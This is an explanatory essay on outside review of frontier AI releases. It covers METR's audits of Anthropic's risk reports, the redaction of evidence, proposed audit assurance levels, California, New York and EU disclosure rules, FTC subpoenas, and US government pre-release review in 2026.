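METR has completed several reviews of this kind. The most instructive, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examines the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

Anthropic's tests could no longer show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer.

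Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, but did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these exchanges, though it received only summaries. It thought that this selective follow-up could still bias the answers, as could the survey's opening line, which told employees that the company would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

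Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR found this out because, unlike readers of the public report, it could question Anthropic's staff and see private material, including the survey questions and an internal critique of the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its view partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating dangerous research. The people who approved the launch in February could not have known about those months of use. The conclusion was probably right, but a headline such as "outside reviewers agree" would leave out METR's criticism of the evidence.

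The review began on 6 March and METR published it on 8 May. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact the text, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never been published. METR (2026) published its original review alongside a version written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. This is a good practice, because otherwise a company could fix its report in response to criticism and leave readers thinking it had been sound from the start.

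### Deeper access, and the evidence it left out

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it.

The terms changed in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications but kept the right to require redactions in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and office space.

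The first large result came on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

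Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but the redactions mean that no other expert can check the reasoning. METR did what it could by listing the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

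In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than its own analysis suggested.

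Redactions are most worrying when they cover the evidence closest to a threshold. A reviewer who can't publish that evidence should at least be free to say whether it makes the company's conclusion look stronger or weaker.

### Grades of audit

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes a scale for this. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote it with more than 30 researchers and governance specialists and published it in January 2026, when he launched his nonprofit institute, AVERI.

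The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. According to The Decoder, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the model. As the levels rise, auditors would need more access to the company as well as the model. They would read internal documents and interview staff, and at the higher levels they would keep checking instead of making one visit. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", good enough for governments that don't trust each other, and auditors would need to be able to detect deliberate deception by the company.

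An audit's level describes how much confidence the audit can support, not how safe the company is. A developer could give auditors excellent access and still get a very negative report, while another could pass a Level 1 audit because the auditor never saw the problem.

By this standard, a week of testing through an ordinary programming interface is close to Level 1. METR's autumn work at Anthropic went well beyond that because its staff could use internal tools and question employees. Anthropic still decided what the public could read, however. Level 4 is still a goal, because it requires ways to verify a company's computing and records without relying on its word.

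Deeper audits need skilled people, and Fortune (2026) asks whether there are enough. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. At that rate, answering four such questions at six companies twice a year would take roughly 30 full-time specialists. That is a small number for an industry of this size, but it is harder to find 30 who do not work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

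Funding can create the same conflict. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its funders include a company that insures AI risks and employees of leading AI developers. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, but an institute that sets standards for developers should disclose donations from their employees, as AVERI has done.

### What the laws require

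California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all specify what developers must write down. Amendments have brought New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's.

| | California | New York, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A safety framework covering thresholds, safeguards, security, internal use and governance | A similar framework, in somewhat more detail | A framework, and a Model Report with the reasons for going ahead |
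| Publish | The framework; at each launch, a summary of the risk assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' role | Much the same | Summaries of both documents, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Send to the government | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Much the same, to a new state office | The full framework and Model Report |
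| Keep | Whatever the company redacted from its published documents, for five years | Much the same | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, for ten years after launch |

The two state laws impose their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing could therefore release it without the report these laws would otherwise require.

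California's most important rule is that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which is the basis of the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of at most $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue would probably fear the publicity more than the fine.

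A developer in California can still change its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording, and disclose and justify the change almost a month later. The law helps by making such changes public, but it doesn't stop a company from changing a threshold to fit a model's test results.

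The EU code requires more evidence. A signatory normally has to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or it has searched for such evaluators and found none. It must give those evaluators free access to the model, as Fortune notes.

### Could an outsider reconstruct the decision?

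Even if all three sets of rules covered M, neither the state laws nor the EU code would let a member of the public reconstruct the company's decision to release it. A researcher who read the published documents could learn the threshold, a summary of the test and perhaps that M failed. She would probably not see the head of evaluation's dissent, the waiver or the 400 answers. Without the fingerprints, she could not tell whether users got the version that the evaluators tested.

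California's attorney general could demand more in an investigation, but only if the company still had it. The five-year retention rule covers information that the company redacted from a published document, so it does not stop the company from deleting raw logs that never went into such a document.

The EU's AI Office is in a much better position. Signatories to the code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management, as well as the evaluation results, and be able to compile the records when the office asks. The code does not require signatures, fingerprints or a record of each adviser's objections. An official could therefore reconstruct most of the reasoning behind M's release but might be unable to prove that the documents were the originals.

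New York came close to a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced both provisions with wording closer to California's. The record-keeping rule would have been a small burden for any company that already keeps a proper evidence bundle, and it would have helped investigators more than another published summary.

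### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

An agency can also obtain records without a law on AI safety. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

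The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In a deception case, it would examine whether a company misled its customers, for instance by advertising a safeguard that was switched off. This is close to a procedural review, except that the company can't choose the reviewer or easily refuse to answer.

Investigators could use the subpoenas to reconstruct a release decision in more detail than the published reports allow. But they can collect only the records the companies kept, and the public may never see most of them. The investigation covers past conduct and gives the FTC no role in approving future models. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

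### Government review before release in 2026

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests models for the government. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to block a release.

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order is aimed particularly at models with strong cybersecurity abilities and gives national security agencies a role in examining them. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).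 A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a law from Congress to impose a new licence on private companies.

In practice, the government had more influence than the order suggests.

| Means | Legal force | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | Voluntary agreements | No |
| The June order's 30-day review | Voluntary | No |
| Requests to limit who gets a model | None that the government has published | Only if the company agrees |
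| Export controls | Binding | Yes, in effect |
| The September accord | Voluntary | No |

In June, export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already in use, for everyone. This was the clearest evidence that the government could take a model off the market when it wanted to, though the controls were not a general system for approving releases.

In July the Trump administration began dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries CNBC's reporting, adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the administration does not give approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that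 depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order.

The administration finished a framework for its voluntary tests in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported the next month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still not public in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and lists what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before launch.

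On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called "super intelligence". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". That fairly describes the accord's legal force, though critics can hold the companies to their public promise of outside audits.

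Congress could make review compulsory. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

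Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw it. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Should review be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory review is that a voluntary system works worst for the developers who most need reviewing. A reckless company can decline review and reach the market before a careful one that may accept a month's delay. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports related doubts about the June order, because companies can't easily tell what they gain by handing over a model. If every developer had to submit to the same review, careful ones would no longer be at a disadvantage for accepting it.

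Governments also know things that companies don't. A weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, even when that judgment requires secret information. And people who never agreed to a model's risks have some claim to be represented when a company accepts those risks on everyone's behalf.

The most common objection is that review would delay release, which is a serious concern when a model could help defenders, as M could help hospitals. But 30 days is about 21 working days, which is very close to the period given as appropriate in the EU code for most evaluations of systemic risk, and much longer than the week that outside testers have often had. Much of the review could also take place during the company's own tests. A fixed deadline would limit the harm from delay, as long as the company could launch if the government missed it.

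Secrecy is a more serious problem with the American system as it stood in 2026. The government has to keep some test questions secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train on the answers. It has much less reason to hide which models it reviews or how it makes decisions. If officials can set the standard after seeing a model, they can make any result a pass or a failure, just as a company can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI systems solely on trust in institutions and calls for verifiable evidence. Government reviewers should also provide such evidence for their decisions.

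The hardest objection to answer is that government review could be used politically. An administration that decides who gets a model could favour its allies, punish a company that criticises it or keep a powerful tool for its own agencies. It could also approve a dangerous model because it wants the military advantage or fears falling behind China. Nothing in the public record proves that any 2026 decision was political in this sense. But because the framework is unpublished and there are no written reasons, outsiders could not tell an honest decision from a political one.

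A law could reduce this risk in much the same way a company does. CAISI could test the model and publish what it safely can, while a different official decides whether to allow its release, using criteria set in advance. The official would have to give written reasons for a refusal, which a court could examine, in private if necessary. A determined government could still abuse the power, but these protections would leave evidence of the abuse.

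Congress could also start with downloadable weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Requiring review of only the most capable downloadable models would delay far fewer launches than a general licence. But it would not cover weights published abroad, so only American developers would have to accept the delay.
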